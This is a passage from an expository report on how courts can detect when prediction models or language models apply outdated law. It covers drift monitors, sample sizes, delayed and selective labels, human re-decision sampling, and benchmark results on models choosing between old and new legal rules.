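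Their monitor keeps a fading average of each rate, in which recent cases count most. It updates recall only when a positive outcome arrives and specificity only when a negative one does. It then adds up, for the two rates,

(current rate − reference rate)² / (variance of current rate + variance of reference rate)

and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold. Prati and de Faria set the threshold by simulation so that 5% of complete runs without any change produce a false alarm.

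Across 144 simulated settings, label shift caused practically no extra false alarms for the new monitor, but it raised DDM's chance of a false alarm by up to 70 percentage points when the classifier was better on one outcome than on the other. The new monitor detected a sudden 20-point fall in specificity in 86% of runs, with a median delay of 119 cases in the shorter runs. It detected a 20-point fall in recall in only 53% of runs, because positive cases were often rare. The detection rate for that fall was 19% with about 25 positive cases after the change and 85% with about 250.

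This protection is less useful for courts, because label shift fits medical diagnosis better than adjudication. In courts, a change in the mix of facts is more likely, and it can change both rates. If posted-notice cases doubled to 400 a month before any ruling, specificity would fall from 85% to 81% (290 of 360) even though the law had not changed.

Prati and de Faria encountered this problem with electricity-market and airline data. When they replayed the cases in their original order, thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs without an injected change. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed these false alarms, but the monitor then detected almost nothing.

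The monitoring needs a further adjustment when a court has more than two possible outcomes. If the court can allow, dismiss or remit an appeal, specificity for "allow" combines dismissed and remitted appeals, so it changes when their mix changes. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor, for each true outcome, how often the model predicts each possible outcome.

### Betting that the old pattern has ended

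A conformal test martingale monitors cases by betting repeatedly against exchangeability, the assumption that new cases are interchangeable with old ones. Each case gets a conformity score, such as the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The monitor ranks this score among all scores so far and converts the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1, with low values for outcomes to which the model gave a low probability. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values spread evenly over that range, and no betting strategy can expect to make money.

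The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets on each p-value. If the cases are exchangeable, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the capital reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. CUSUM, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

In the eviction example, the model's errors make up the lowest tenth of the scores before the ruling, so they get p-values below 0.1. One possible bet multiplies the capital by 2.6 if the p-value is below 0.1 and by 0.82 otherwise. Under the old rule, this bet breaks even on average, since 0.1 × 2.6 + 0.9 × 0.82 is about 1. Just after the ruling, 26% of cases get p-values below 0.1, and a capital of 1 grows to 20 in about 29 outcomes.

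The CUSUM scores, +0.96 and −0.20, are the logarithms of 2.6 and 0.82, so this martingale is CUSUM without the reset. As a result, its capital shrinks to almost nothing over 1,000 quiet cases, and recovering would then take 800 or more outcomes. Practical versions therefore spread the capital over several bets or hold some of it back.

A martingale detects only changes that affect its scores. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows how large a change it can miss. The example has one numerical fact, X, and one numerical outcome, Y. Both have a mean of 0 at first, and Y is on average half of X. The score is the true probability density of the outcome given the fact. After 10,000 cases, the means change to 20 for X and 10 for Y, so the new cases form a completely separate cluster. The p-values are still evenly spread, and the capital does not grow. After a much smaller change,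 to means of 2 for both X and Y, the capital exceeds 10²⁵⁵.

The monitor did not detect the larger change because Y was still on average half of X. P(X) had changed but P(Y|X) had not, so this was a covariate shift, and the predictions were as good as before. Solozobov mistakenly describes the result as the reverse case, in which the distribution of the facts stays the same and their relationship to the outcome changes. This insensitivity is useful to someone watching for a new rule, because the monitor does not react to a change in the facts if the same facts would still lead to the same legal outcome.

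Other blind spots are more dangerous. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) proves that no martingale can detect a change that leaves the distribution of its scores the same. Some changes in P(Y|X) do this. Suppose a model predicts damages, and awards used to fall above and below its predictions equally often. After a ruling, they always fall above, by the same amounts as before. If the score is based only on the size of the error, its distribution stays the same and the martingale cannot detect the change.

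The choice of score can turn the martingale into an input-based detector. In that paper's image experiment, the score was the model's confidence in its own prediction, which does not depend on the true label. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced handwritten digits with letters that the model classified with matching confidence, and the martingale did not react. By the proof in the previous section, it would not react to an overruling either.

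*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted martingales to tell a new rule from a new mix of facts. It weights each old case by how much more or less common its facts have become. If posted-notice cases rise from a fifth to a third of the docket, each old posted-notice case counts 1.67 times and every other old case 0.83 times. With correct weights, a new mix alone leaves the p-values evenly spread, so the capital should grow only if the same facts now lead to different outcomes.

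The weighting fails if the new facts have no counterpart among the old cases, as when a court that handles residential leases receives its first shop leases. *WATCH* is therefore designed to diagnose each alarm as either a concept shift or an extreme covariate shift. It also has to estimate the weights, and bad estimates could still make a change in the mix of cases look like a new rule.

### How many outcomes a monitor needs

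The number of outcomes needed depends mostly on how far accuracy falls. Suppose a court collects n outcomes and tests whether the error rate has risen from p₀ to p₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual approximation is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%.

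For the notice ruling, the error rate rises from 10% to 26%, and n is about 30. If the ruling affects only 2% of cases, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 11.6%, and n is about 2,300. At 1,000 cases a month, it takes about a day to collect 30 outcomes and about ten weeks to collect 2,300.

The court can do much better by monitoring the affected issue separately, because the model's accuracy on those cases falls from 90% to 10%. It could check two of these cases and raise an alarm if the model got both wrong. The chance of an alarm would be 1% under the old rule (0.1²) and 81% under the new rule (0.9²).

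But the court does not know in advance which issue the next ruling will concern. If it monitors 500 issues this way, it can expect five false alarms each time it checks two cases on every issue. If the alarm instead requires at least five errors in six cases, the chance of a false alarm on one issue falls to about 0.006%, so 500 monitors would give one about every 36 rounds. The power also rises to 89%, but the court has to wait for six cases on an issue instead of two.

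| What the court monitors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Outcomes needed | False-alarm chance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, ruling affects 20% | 90% | 74% | about 30 | 5% | 80% |
| All cases, ruling affects 2% | 90% | 88.4% | about 2,300 | 5% | 80% |
| One issue, two errors in two cases | 90% | 10% | 2 | 1% | 81% |
| One issue, five errors in six cases | 90% | 10% | 6 | 0.006% | 89% |

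Five false alarms may be acceptable if a lawyer can dismiss each one by checking for a recent ruling on the issue. Defining the issues before the ruling is harder. If the court's list has an entry for "notice" but none for "notice posted on the door", and posted notices are a fifth of the notice cases, accuracy on the "notice" entry falls only from 90% to 74%. The monitor then needs about 30 notice cases to detect the drop.

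The calculations are also optimistic because they assume that every judge applies the new rule at once. If only half do so in the first weeks, recorded accuracy falls to 82%, and the court needs about 104 outcomes instead of 30.

They also assume that the cases are independent. Prati and de Faria found that on the electricity data, the variance of the recent error rate was about nine times what it would be if the errors were independent, while on the airline data it was almost exactly what independence predicts. Court cases might be similarly clustered if one landlord files 50 claims with the same defective notice. If the variance were nine times as large, about 270 outcomes would be needed instead of 30.

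Finally, each calculation is for a single test. A court that repeats a 5% test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. CUSUM and martingales allow for this because their designers choose the threshold for continuous monitoring.

### When the outcomes arrive late

The discussion so far has assumed that each outcome arrives as soon as the model makes its prediction. Computer scientists usually call label delay verification latency. In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) define it as the time between the arrival of the facts and the arrival of the label, and treat a label that never comes as infinitely delayed. They note that researchers have not yet thoroughly studied the setting where labels are late and some never arrive. Courts are usually in this position. In consumer credit,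 Solozobov puts the delay at 12 to 36 months, because lenders have to wait for loans to mature.

Suppose judges decide the eviction cases six months after the model's prediction. By the time the first case filed after the ruling has an outcome, the model will have made about 960 additional wrong predictions (160 a month for six months). Some evidence arrives sooner if the system only recommends outcomes and the ruling applies to pending cases, because judges then apply the new rule from the day after the ruling, even in cases where the model made its prediction months earlier. An amendment with transitional provisions provides no such early evidence, because pending cases stay under the old text.

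In *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) tested how label delay affects ADWIN. When labels were few or late, ADWIN missed the drift or reported it after the model had recovered through retraining. On one simulated data set, it did well only if experts labelled more than 25% of the cases and the labels arrived within 200 cases, which is about six days on the eviction docket.

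Castellani and colleagues therefore switched to a detector that uses only the facts, and it found the drift promptly. This worked because they had created the drift by corrupting the most informative features, whereas a ruling leaves those features intact.

The delay can also depend on the result. Landlords may win uncontested cases within weeks, while tenants win only after a hearing months later. The first outcomes after the notice ruling would then be mostly landlord wins, and the model would look better than it is.

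Prati and de Faria offer a partial remedy for missing labels in general. Until a label arrives, their method uses the model's own probabilities in its place, adjusted to match the outcomes known so far. They show that the resulting error depends on how accurate those probabilities are. After an overruling, the probabilities still reflect the old rule, so the substitutes hide the change. If labels take longer to arrive than the monitoring window lasts, the window contains only substitutes.

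### When only some cases get an outcome

If the machine decides the cases itself, an authoritative outcome may arrive only when somebody appeals. Such outcomes are selective labels, because appealed cases are not a random sample. Suppose the losing side appeals 10% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones. Before the notice ruling, there would be 19 appeals a month, and the appeal court would reverse 10 of them. The reversal rate would be 53%, although only 10% of all decisions would be wrong. After the ruling, appeals would rise to 33 and reversals to 26, an increase that a court could notice.

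But tenants with posted notices may have no lawyer and may not know about the ruling. If they appeal only 1% of decisions, whether the decisions are right or wrong, there are about 17 appeals a month both before and after the ruling, and reversals rise only from about 8 a month to about 10. The appeal record barely changes, even though 160 more people a month get the wrong decision.

Routing creates another gap because most independent outcomes come from the unusual cases that the system sends to adjudicators. A posted notice is routine, so a ruling about it may not change the model's measured accuracy on the human-decided cases. Prati and de Faria describe the same problem in lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan. No statistical correction for the rejected cases can be validated unless someone checks some of them.

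The system's own decisions cannot reveal a change in the law. If the system predicts a landlord win, issues that decision and then records it as the outcome, the prediction always matches the outcome, so measured accuracy is 100% whatever the law is. A model retrained on these records would learn the overruled precedent again, from more examples.

The problem remains in a weaker form if judges only tend to follow the recommendation. If they adopt it without checking in half of the cases, measured accuracy falls from 95% to 87% instead of from 90% to 74%. A monitor would then need about 65 outcomes instead of 30.

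### Having people re-decide a random sample

The remedy is to draw machine-decided cases at random and have a human adjudicator decide each one without seeing the machine's answer. Prati and de Faria explain that the sample has to be random so that the choice of cases does not depend on the facts or the prediction. The checked cases then represent the whole docket, and their error rate is an unbiased estimate of the machine's. The drawback is a smaller sample, since checking 3% of cases gives 3% of the outcomes.

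Many methods for choosing training labels select the cases about which the model is least certain. That selection would miss posted notices, because the model is confident about them. Gomes and colleagues report three conditions from earlier work for sampling labels when the pattern may drift. The sampling has to spread its budget over time, be able to detect changes anywhere in the range of facts, and preserve the distribution of the incoming cases. Uniform random sampling at a steady rate meets all three.

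On the eviction docket, a 3% sample is 30 cases a month, which requires 30 hours of work if each re-decision takes an hour. With this sample, the court would detect the notice ruling in about a month, after roughly 160 additional wrong decisions. For a ruling that affects 2% of cases, the court would need 2,300 re-decisions to detect the fall in overall accuracy, which would take more than six years at this rate.

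Sorting the sampled cases by issue helps reveal the change. If 20 cases a month raise the affected issue, the sample includes one of them about every seven weeks. Two errors in two cases would reveal the ruling after a little over three months. By then, the machine would have made about 53 additional wrong decisions.

The court could instead guarantee two re-decisions a month on every issue. But with 500 issues and 1,000 cases, this means re-deciding the entire docket, so the automation saves nothing. The court could compromise by sampling common or high-stakes issues more heavily and keeping a small random sample of everything else. It would then have to give more weight to cases from the lightly sampled issues when estimating overall accuracy.

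The labelling rate can also vary over time. After detecting drift, Castellani and colleagues requested labels at four times the normal rate for about 143 cases, then at half the normal rate for about 857, which kept the total number of labels the same. The resulting models were considerably more accurate than those trained with a constant labelling rate. A court could do the same after an alarm and direct the extra re-decisions at the issue that triggered it.

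*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), the companion study of online payments, also recommends scheduled checks against true outcomes, at least about once every 30 days. That interval depends largely on how fast Solozobov assumed old evidence loses its value, so a court should not adopt it without reasons of its own.

Human decisions are an imperfect standard because adjudicators disagree, as do the patent examiners discussed in a later section. If the re-deciding adjudicator is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the machine, measured accuracy falls from 82% to 69% instead of from 90% to 74%, and the court needs about 64 re-decisions instead of 30. Shared mistakes are worse, because adjudicators who have not heard of the ruling will agree with the machine and the measured error rate will not change.

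## Tests of language models on cases under old and new law

A language model may have been trained on both the old rule and the new one. The earlier proof that a fixed model's confidence cannot reflect a new ruling does not apply to a change that was already in the training data. Case files also contain dates, so such a model could in principle work out which version of the law applies, or at least be less confident in its answer. Researchers have tested this with Chinese, German, Korean and Indian law.

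### Testing a model before courts have applied the new rule

The usual way to test a model is to compare its predictions with decided cases, but in the first weeks after an amendment, no cases have been decided under the new law. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how a program's output changes when its input changes. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) gives the example of tax software, where the tax should go up if a taxpayer's income goes up. If the tax goes down instead, a tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the correct amount.

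When the law changes, the tester compares predictions under two versions of the rule. In the eviction example, the model would first get a statute that accepts a notice posted on the door and then one that requires personal delivery. The prediction should change from a landlord win to a tenant win if the notice was posted, but stay the same if the landlord handed it to the tenant. A lawyer can work out both expected results from the text of the amendment on the day it appears.

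Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LawShift*, used this method to test five models that predict judgments. They divided each article of the law into six parts: the person who acts, the act, its object, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions and the sentence. Their 31 types of revision widen or narrow an article's scope, add or remove a condition, or alter the sentence. A model passes a test if it produces the outcome that the revision implies for the edited facts.

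The models were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it should change. Large language models adapted better than the other models only when the revision altered the sentence. Han and colleagues found that all the models did better on explicit changes than on implied ones, and suggest that the models may match keywords without understanding the revision.

The good results on unchanged outcomes are weak evidence that the models understood the law, because a model that ignored every revision would pass all of those tests. The failures in *LawShift* look more like a model repeating its old answers than like general inconsistency. Language models do often break simple relations between inputs and outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found violations in 18% of tests on average, across 36 relations. But an erratic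 model would also change predictions that should stay the same. A model that repeats its old answers gives the user no sign that the law has changed.

Metamorphic testing cannot detect a new rule, since someone has to know about the rule to write the test. But the test can show within a day whether a system applies the rule, while outcome-based monitoring may take months because it depends on decisions being issued.

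### Two versions of the law in use at once

*LawShift* tests whether a model can replace one rule with another, but courts often have to keep applying both. Under the principle of non-retroactivity, the law in force when the relevant events happened generally governs the dispute, even if the court decides it years later.

China's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2021, merged and revised earlier statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe one change in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*. If a child of the deceased had already died, the old Succession Law let that child's descendants inherit the child's share. The Code extends this right to the children of a brother or sister who died before the deceased.

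Suppose a woman dies without a will and leaves no spouse, children or parents. She is survived by a sister and the son of a brother who died before her. If she died in 2020, her sister inherits everything, but if she died in 2022, her nephew takes his father's share. A court hearing the case in 2023 would have to decide it differently depending only on the date of her death.

The new law therefore adds a second mapping from facts to outcomes without removing the first, and the date of the events determines which version of the law applies (L in the earlier notation). If the facts X include the date, the correct outcome for a death in 2020 never changes. The new rule applies to deaths from 2021 onwards, a part of X absent from the older training data. An input-based detector could flag these unfamiliar dates, but later dates arrive every month whether or not the law has changed.

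The date alone does not always determine which law applies. The Supreme People's Court's transition rules allow some Code provisions to govern earlier events, for instance to fill a gap in the old law or to better protect the parties' rights. A file can also contain several relevant dates. If the parties signed a contract in 2019 and were still performing it in 2022, a dispute about the later performance can fall under the Code even though the contract predates it.

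### How often models chose the wrong version

To test whether models can make this choice, Huang and colleagues built TALD-Bench from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. They gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. The correct answers were the provisions the court had cited. Half of the judgments applied the Code and half applied earlier statutes. The researchers chose this balance, so it does not show how common old-law cases are.

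The score for a case is the number of provisions the model got right, in the right version, divided by the number selected by the model, the court or both. If the court cited two provisions and the model named one of them correctly and added a wrong one, the score is 1/3. The table gives average scores over four samples of 100 cases of each kind. The last column shows the effect of reminding the model to consider when the events happened.

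| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 13.5% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 1.4% | 11.3% |
| LegalOne-8B | 80.0% | 9.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8% | 2.8% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.7% | 8.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5% | 2.0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 9.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0% | 14.8% | 33.0% |
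| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 23.7% | 41.6% |

All nine models scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors were citations of the Code where earlier law applied, and at most 14% were the reverse.

These scores measure only the choice of law. The Code kept much of the earlier statutes' content, so a model could cite the wrong version and still reach the right outcome. The share of cases with a wrong outcome is therefore probably smaller than the share with the wrong law.

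Lack of knowledge does not explain most of the errors. Huang and colleagues showed the models 50 provisions that the reform had changed substantially and asked whether each came from the Code or the older statute. The models got 88% to 100% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also got more than 80% right on 16 questions about the transitional rules. Those questions stated when the relevant events had happened and asked which law applied, whereas in the real cases the models had to identify timing as an issue without being prompted.

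Newer models do better on old-law cases, but part of the gain comes with lower scores on new-law cases. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to medium reasoning effort, its score rose from 12.4% to 41.0% on old-law cases and fell from 78.8% to 68.2% on new-law cases. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, at its second-highest effort setting, rose from 2.9% to 36.0% on old-law cases and fell from 80.3% to 61.4% on new-law cases. The average of the two scores rose for both models, so they became better at telling the cases apart, but some of the improvement on old-law cases came from citing old law more often in general. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 32% on old-law cases at its highest setting. The companies have since released newer models.

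### What a reminder did to accuracy and uncertainty

The reminder in the last column of the table was to consider the timing of the events and whether the law applied retroactively. Although it gave no instructions for choosing between the versions, it raised the old-law score of every model in the table. This suggests the models had some of the necessary ability but did not use it by default. A stronger hint, which also summarised non-retroactivity and its exceptions, raised Qwen3-80B's score further to 51.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2's to 43.6%, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 15.6%.

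Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that just made models more likely to cite old statutes would also raise these scores, but it would make the models less accurate on new-law cases. A court that wanted to use such a hint would have to test it on both kinds of cases.

The hints also made the models' predictions less certain. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities is zero if one token has all the probability, and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Huang and colleagues averaged the entropy over the places where the model's written reasoning named a law or discussed its period of validity.

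Huang and colleagues measured how hints affected four models they ran on their own computers, so the scores differ from those in the table. For Qwen3-30B, the strong hint raised the score from 2.0% to 45.0% and the average entropy from 0.315 to 0.462. Both measures also rose for the other three models. The researchers suggest that the hints made the models reconsider a choice they would otherwise have treated as settled.

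This is a problem for a system that sends uncertain cases to a human. Without a hint, the models were almost always wrong about the old-law cases, and the entropy of their predictions was comparatively low. A system with a fixed entropy threshold would therefore have sent fewer of these cases to an adjudicator without the hint than with it, even though the models were wrong more often. The experiment covered only old-law cases, so it does not show whether entropy was higher for them than for new-law cases, which anyone designing such a system would need to know.

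### Amendments that came after training

A model cannot have learned about an amendment passed after its training ended. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German law in both this situation and the Chinese one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview generated 697 questions from successive versions of six statutes, and legal experts accepted 312.

Of these, 115 concern amendments made after 1 November 2024, by which time the two models tested on them had finished training. In one, a tenant objects by e-mail on 20 February 2025 to the termination of a lease. Before 1 January 2025, the objection had to be in writing with a handwritten signature, but since then an e-mail has been sufficient. In the other 197 questions, an older version of at least one provision governs the events. In one, a police officer orders a blood test from a driver in March 2017, five months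 before an amendment allowed officers to do this without a judge in such cases.

The models answered from memory, with web search, or with retrieval limited by date. Date-limited retrieval works as follows:

1. The system extracts the date of the events from the question.
2. The language model identifies the relevant statute.
3. The system discards every version of the statute's provisions that was not in force on that date.
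4. It selects the most relevant of the remaining provisions and gives their full text to the model, which then answers.

The table shows the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome. The retrieval column gives results for the variant that selects provisions by their similarity to the question.

| Questions | Model | From memory | Web search | Date-limited retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
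| Amended after training (115) | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Amended after training (115) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| Older version of one provision (113) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Older version of one provision (113) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| Older version of one provision (113) | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

The figures for answers from memory overstate what the models know, because many questions have only two possible answers and a guess would often be right. Neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning from memory for any of the 115 questions on amendments made after its training. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with those of a legal expert on a sample of 192.

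A second retrieval variant, in which the model chose provisions from the statute's table of contents, performed about as well on the post-training questions. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially, so the filter seems to matter more than the search method. Retrieval was less effective on the 84 questions that required several provisions. ChatGPT-5.2 with the similarity variant reached a fully correct outcome on only 57.1% of them.

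These results support the earlier suggestion to give the model the applicable law as an input. But the test questions contain a date that simple pattern matching can find, whereas a real file may contain dozens of dates. Huang and colleagues point out that filtering by date alone cannot determine which event is legally decisive. The system also depends on its database of past versions of the law, which Prior and colleagues took from a private website because Germany has no official machine-readable record.

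An error in that database would probably carry over into the answers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which outdated documents led models to change answers they had previously got right. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models in that study. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on European Union law after altering the legal texts they were given, for instance by changing their effective dates. The models tended to rely on the altered texts over what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more.

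### Models that knew the law had changed

In the Korean test, *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), the prompt summarizes a judgment and explains how the law changed before or after it. The model must choose which of four combinations of the date of the act and the date of the trial would lead to the same result. Of the 100 questions, 48 concern a change of precedent, 44 a ruling that a statute was unconstitutional, and 8 an amendment. It is the only one of these tests in which court rulings account for most of the changes.

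With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 60.0% of the questions where the new rule applied but only 5.3% of those where the old rule applied. Guessing would give 25%. At high reasoning effort, it scored 76.7% on new-rule questions and 49.3% on old-rule questions. When Gemini 3 Flash's effort rose from minimal to low, its score rose from 72.7% to 82.0% on new-rule questions and from 20.0% to 72.0% on old-rule questions. Extra reasoning helped much more than it did for most of the models in the Chinese test, possibly because the prompt had already described the change and the models only had to work out its consequences.

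Jung and colleagues also asked models to identify why a legal outcome had changed. At low effort, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 90.5% of the changes that came from a new or invalidated text but only 44.9% of those that came from a reversal of precedent. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, at 71.4% and 53.9%. Each category contains fewer than 30 questions, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that models are worse at classifying reversals of precedent, even when given a description of the change. A later section discusses whether models can recognise an overruling in the text of a judgment.

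### Whether confidence fell with accuracy

Wrong answers matter less for routing if the model flags them as uncertain. The German test gave the models a standard sentence for refusing to answer when they had too little information. When answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 never used it on the 115 questions about later amendments, although only 46 of its answers had a fully correct outcome. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the same questions. Refusals were not limited to later amendments, since Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions about older versions of a single provision, where the change was not necessarily new to it. The test included no questions on unchanged law, so we can't tell whether either Claude model refused more often because the law had changed.

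In an Indian test, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 contract cases to three chatbots and asked them directly for a confidence score. The chatbots were ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Perplexity's Sonar, and Meta AI in WhatsApp, which did not show its model version. Ten of the cases depended on a 2018 amendment about specific performance, an order that makes a party carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges previously had discretion over whether to grant this remedy, but under the amendment they must normally grant it.

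| System | Correct, other cases | Correct, 2018 amendment | Average confidence, all cases | Errors | Errors with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46 of 50 | 7 of 10 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 40 of 50 | 6 of 10 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 36 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

John and colleagues describe a steep drop in accuracy on the amendment cases. The evidence for this is weak because there were only ten such cases, and each system got only one more case right in the category on damages and contract terms, which did not test the amendment. The confidence results are clearer for Meta AI, which gave all 19 of its wrong answers a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. Its confidence scores therefore gave no warning of its five errors on the amendment cases. The published averages for the other two systems cover all 60 cases and do not show whether confidence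 was lower on the amendment cases.

Instructing each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict may have inflated these scores. In one case, Meta AI gave its answer 10 out of 10, treating it as settled whether the amendment applied to earlier contracts. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024, which left the question open.

Language models can also be highly confident in wrong legal answers when the law has not changed. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi and European data protection law and found that their average stated confidence was 0.95 for correct answers and 0.84 for incorrect ones. The scores overlapped so much that no confidence threshold could have removed most fabricated citations without also removing most correct answers.

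A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, gave somewhat better results in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). When none of the legal holdings offered was correct, it still chose a holding in 60% of the items, with an average confidence of 0.91. Rejecting answers with confidence below 0.90 removed many of these wrong choices, but finding the right threshold required labelled data. For a new rule, the labels would have to come from cases decided under it, and a court with enough such cases could measure the model's accuracy directly.

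Models also often fail to identify when a relevant provision is missing. Another part of the Korean test gave them some of the provisions needed to answer a legal question and checked whether they could identify that another was missing. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to low reduced its accuracy on these questions from 71.7% to 65.1%.

### Why some tests find a bias to old law and others to new

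Models preferred the new law in the Chinese and Korean tests but applied the old law in John and colleagues' study and in part of the German test. Much of the difference comes from when the law changed. If an amendment came after training, as in some of the German questions, a model working from memory has only the old text. The Civil Code and the Indian amendment were years old when researchers tested the models, so a lack of training data is a less likely explanation there.

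The choice of questions also limits which bias a test can find. If every correct answer depends on the old version of a law, a model that picks the wrong version will appear to prefer newer law. The Indian amendment cases mostly required the new law, so picking the wrong version there would usually look like a preference for older law. TALD-Bench is stronger evidence of a real preference because it has equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, and the errors still went mainly in one direction.

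John and colleagues suggest that the Indian results reflect the training data, in which the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the newer statute. They present this as a hypothesis, since they could not examine the models' training. The hypothesis also doesn't fit every error. In one amendment case, Perplexity gave a seven-day period for remedying a breach, which appears in neither version of the law. The amended Act requires 30 days' notice.

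The Chinese results suggest a different cause. Without instructions about timing, a model may treat a legal question as one about current law. The improvement after a mere reminder fits this explanation, but it does not rule out that the training data also has an effect.

Web search can add a bias toward newer law. Prior and colleagues divided the questions about older law into those set before and after 30 October 2014. With web search, the models scored 20 to 24 percentage points higher on the later group. Without it, the differences were small and not statistically significant. The researchers think search engines favour current versions of statutes. They describe their evidence of bias in the models themselves as mixed.

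Updating a court's system can therefore reverse the direction of the error. A model trained before an amendment will apply the old law to new events. A replacement trained on the amendment may apply it to old events too, while cases about those events are still arriving. A court that checks the replacement only on new-law cases would see accuracy recover and miss the new errors. To catch them, it would have to monitor accuracy separately for cases under each version of the law.

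## What dated court decisions show about drift

Court archives record what judges decided and when, so researchers can process the decisions in date order to look for the point where the law changed, and they have done so since at least 1995. A change in the law can show up in these records, but so can a change in the kinds of cases, in procedure or in how someone labelled the outcomes.

### A detector for "good faith" in bankruptcy

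In *Detecting Change in Legal Concepts* (1995), Rissland and Friedman tracked the meaning of "good faith" in US personal bankruptcy. Under Chapter 13 of the Bankruptcy Code, a debtor proposes a plan to repay creditors over several years, and a judge may approve it only if the debtor proposed it in good faith. The Code does not define the phrase, so the courts determined its meaning. Rissland and Friedman described 55 decisions from 1980 to 1990 by 61 features each and fed them in date order to a program that learns decision trees.

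A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the plan repays more than a certain share of the debt, and gives an outcome at the end of each branch. The program picks the questions that best separate the cases courts decided one way from those they decided the other way. The detector measured how much the tree changed with each new case:

1. Add the next case with its outcome, and learn a new tree.
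2. Compare the new tree with the previous one and find the places where they differ.
3. Add up the differences, discounting each by its depth in the tree. The total is the structural instability.
4. Test whether the instability shows a trend over 12 cases.

The discount gives less weight to changes lower in the tree because every case passes through the top question, but only a few reach one near the end of a branch. If the weight halved at each level, for instance, a new question at the top would count 1, one on the next level ½, and one below that ¼. The trend test guards against single odd cases, which can rearrange a small tree even when the law hasn't changed.

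The detector signalled a change by about case 18. Case 17 was *Estus*, a 1982 ruling in which a federal appeals court refused to set a minimum repayment as a condition of good faith and listed eleven factors for judges to weigh. The timing is impressive, but one landmark in one series of cases cannot show how often the detector would raise false alarms. If the 12 cases in the trend test ended at the signal, only two of them dated from *Estus* or later, so the trend must have begun earlier. Courts may already have been moving towards the new approach. The tree may also have been unstable, because with 61 features and fewer than 20 cases, many different questions separate the cases equally well.

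After the signal, a new tree replaced the old one and predicted later cases less accurately. *Estus* had refined the earlier rule without contradicting it, so most of what the old tree had learned was still correct. A signal that the law has changed is therefore not by itself a reason to discard the older cases.

Like the error-rate monitors described earlier, this detector needs decided outcomes, because it learns its tree from them. It does not need a model's predictions, and a lawyer can see from the tree which questions have changed. But the tree can also change when the law has not. For example, a surge in eviction cases involving shop leases could put "commercial tenant" at the top of the tree.

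Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, measured how the age of training data affects a model's performance on UK and EU legislation and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They trained one model on the older half of the training data and another on the recent half, then tested both on later documents. The model trained on the recent half did better on all six tasks, and training on both halves gave better results still. In identifying which articles of the Convention the Court had found violated, the macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the possible labels) was 47.7 with the older half, 52.3 with the recent half and 53.3 with both.

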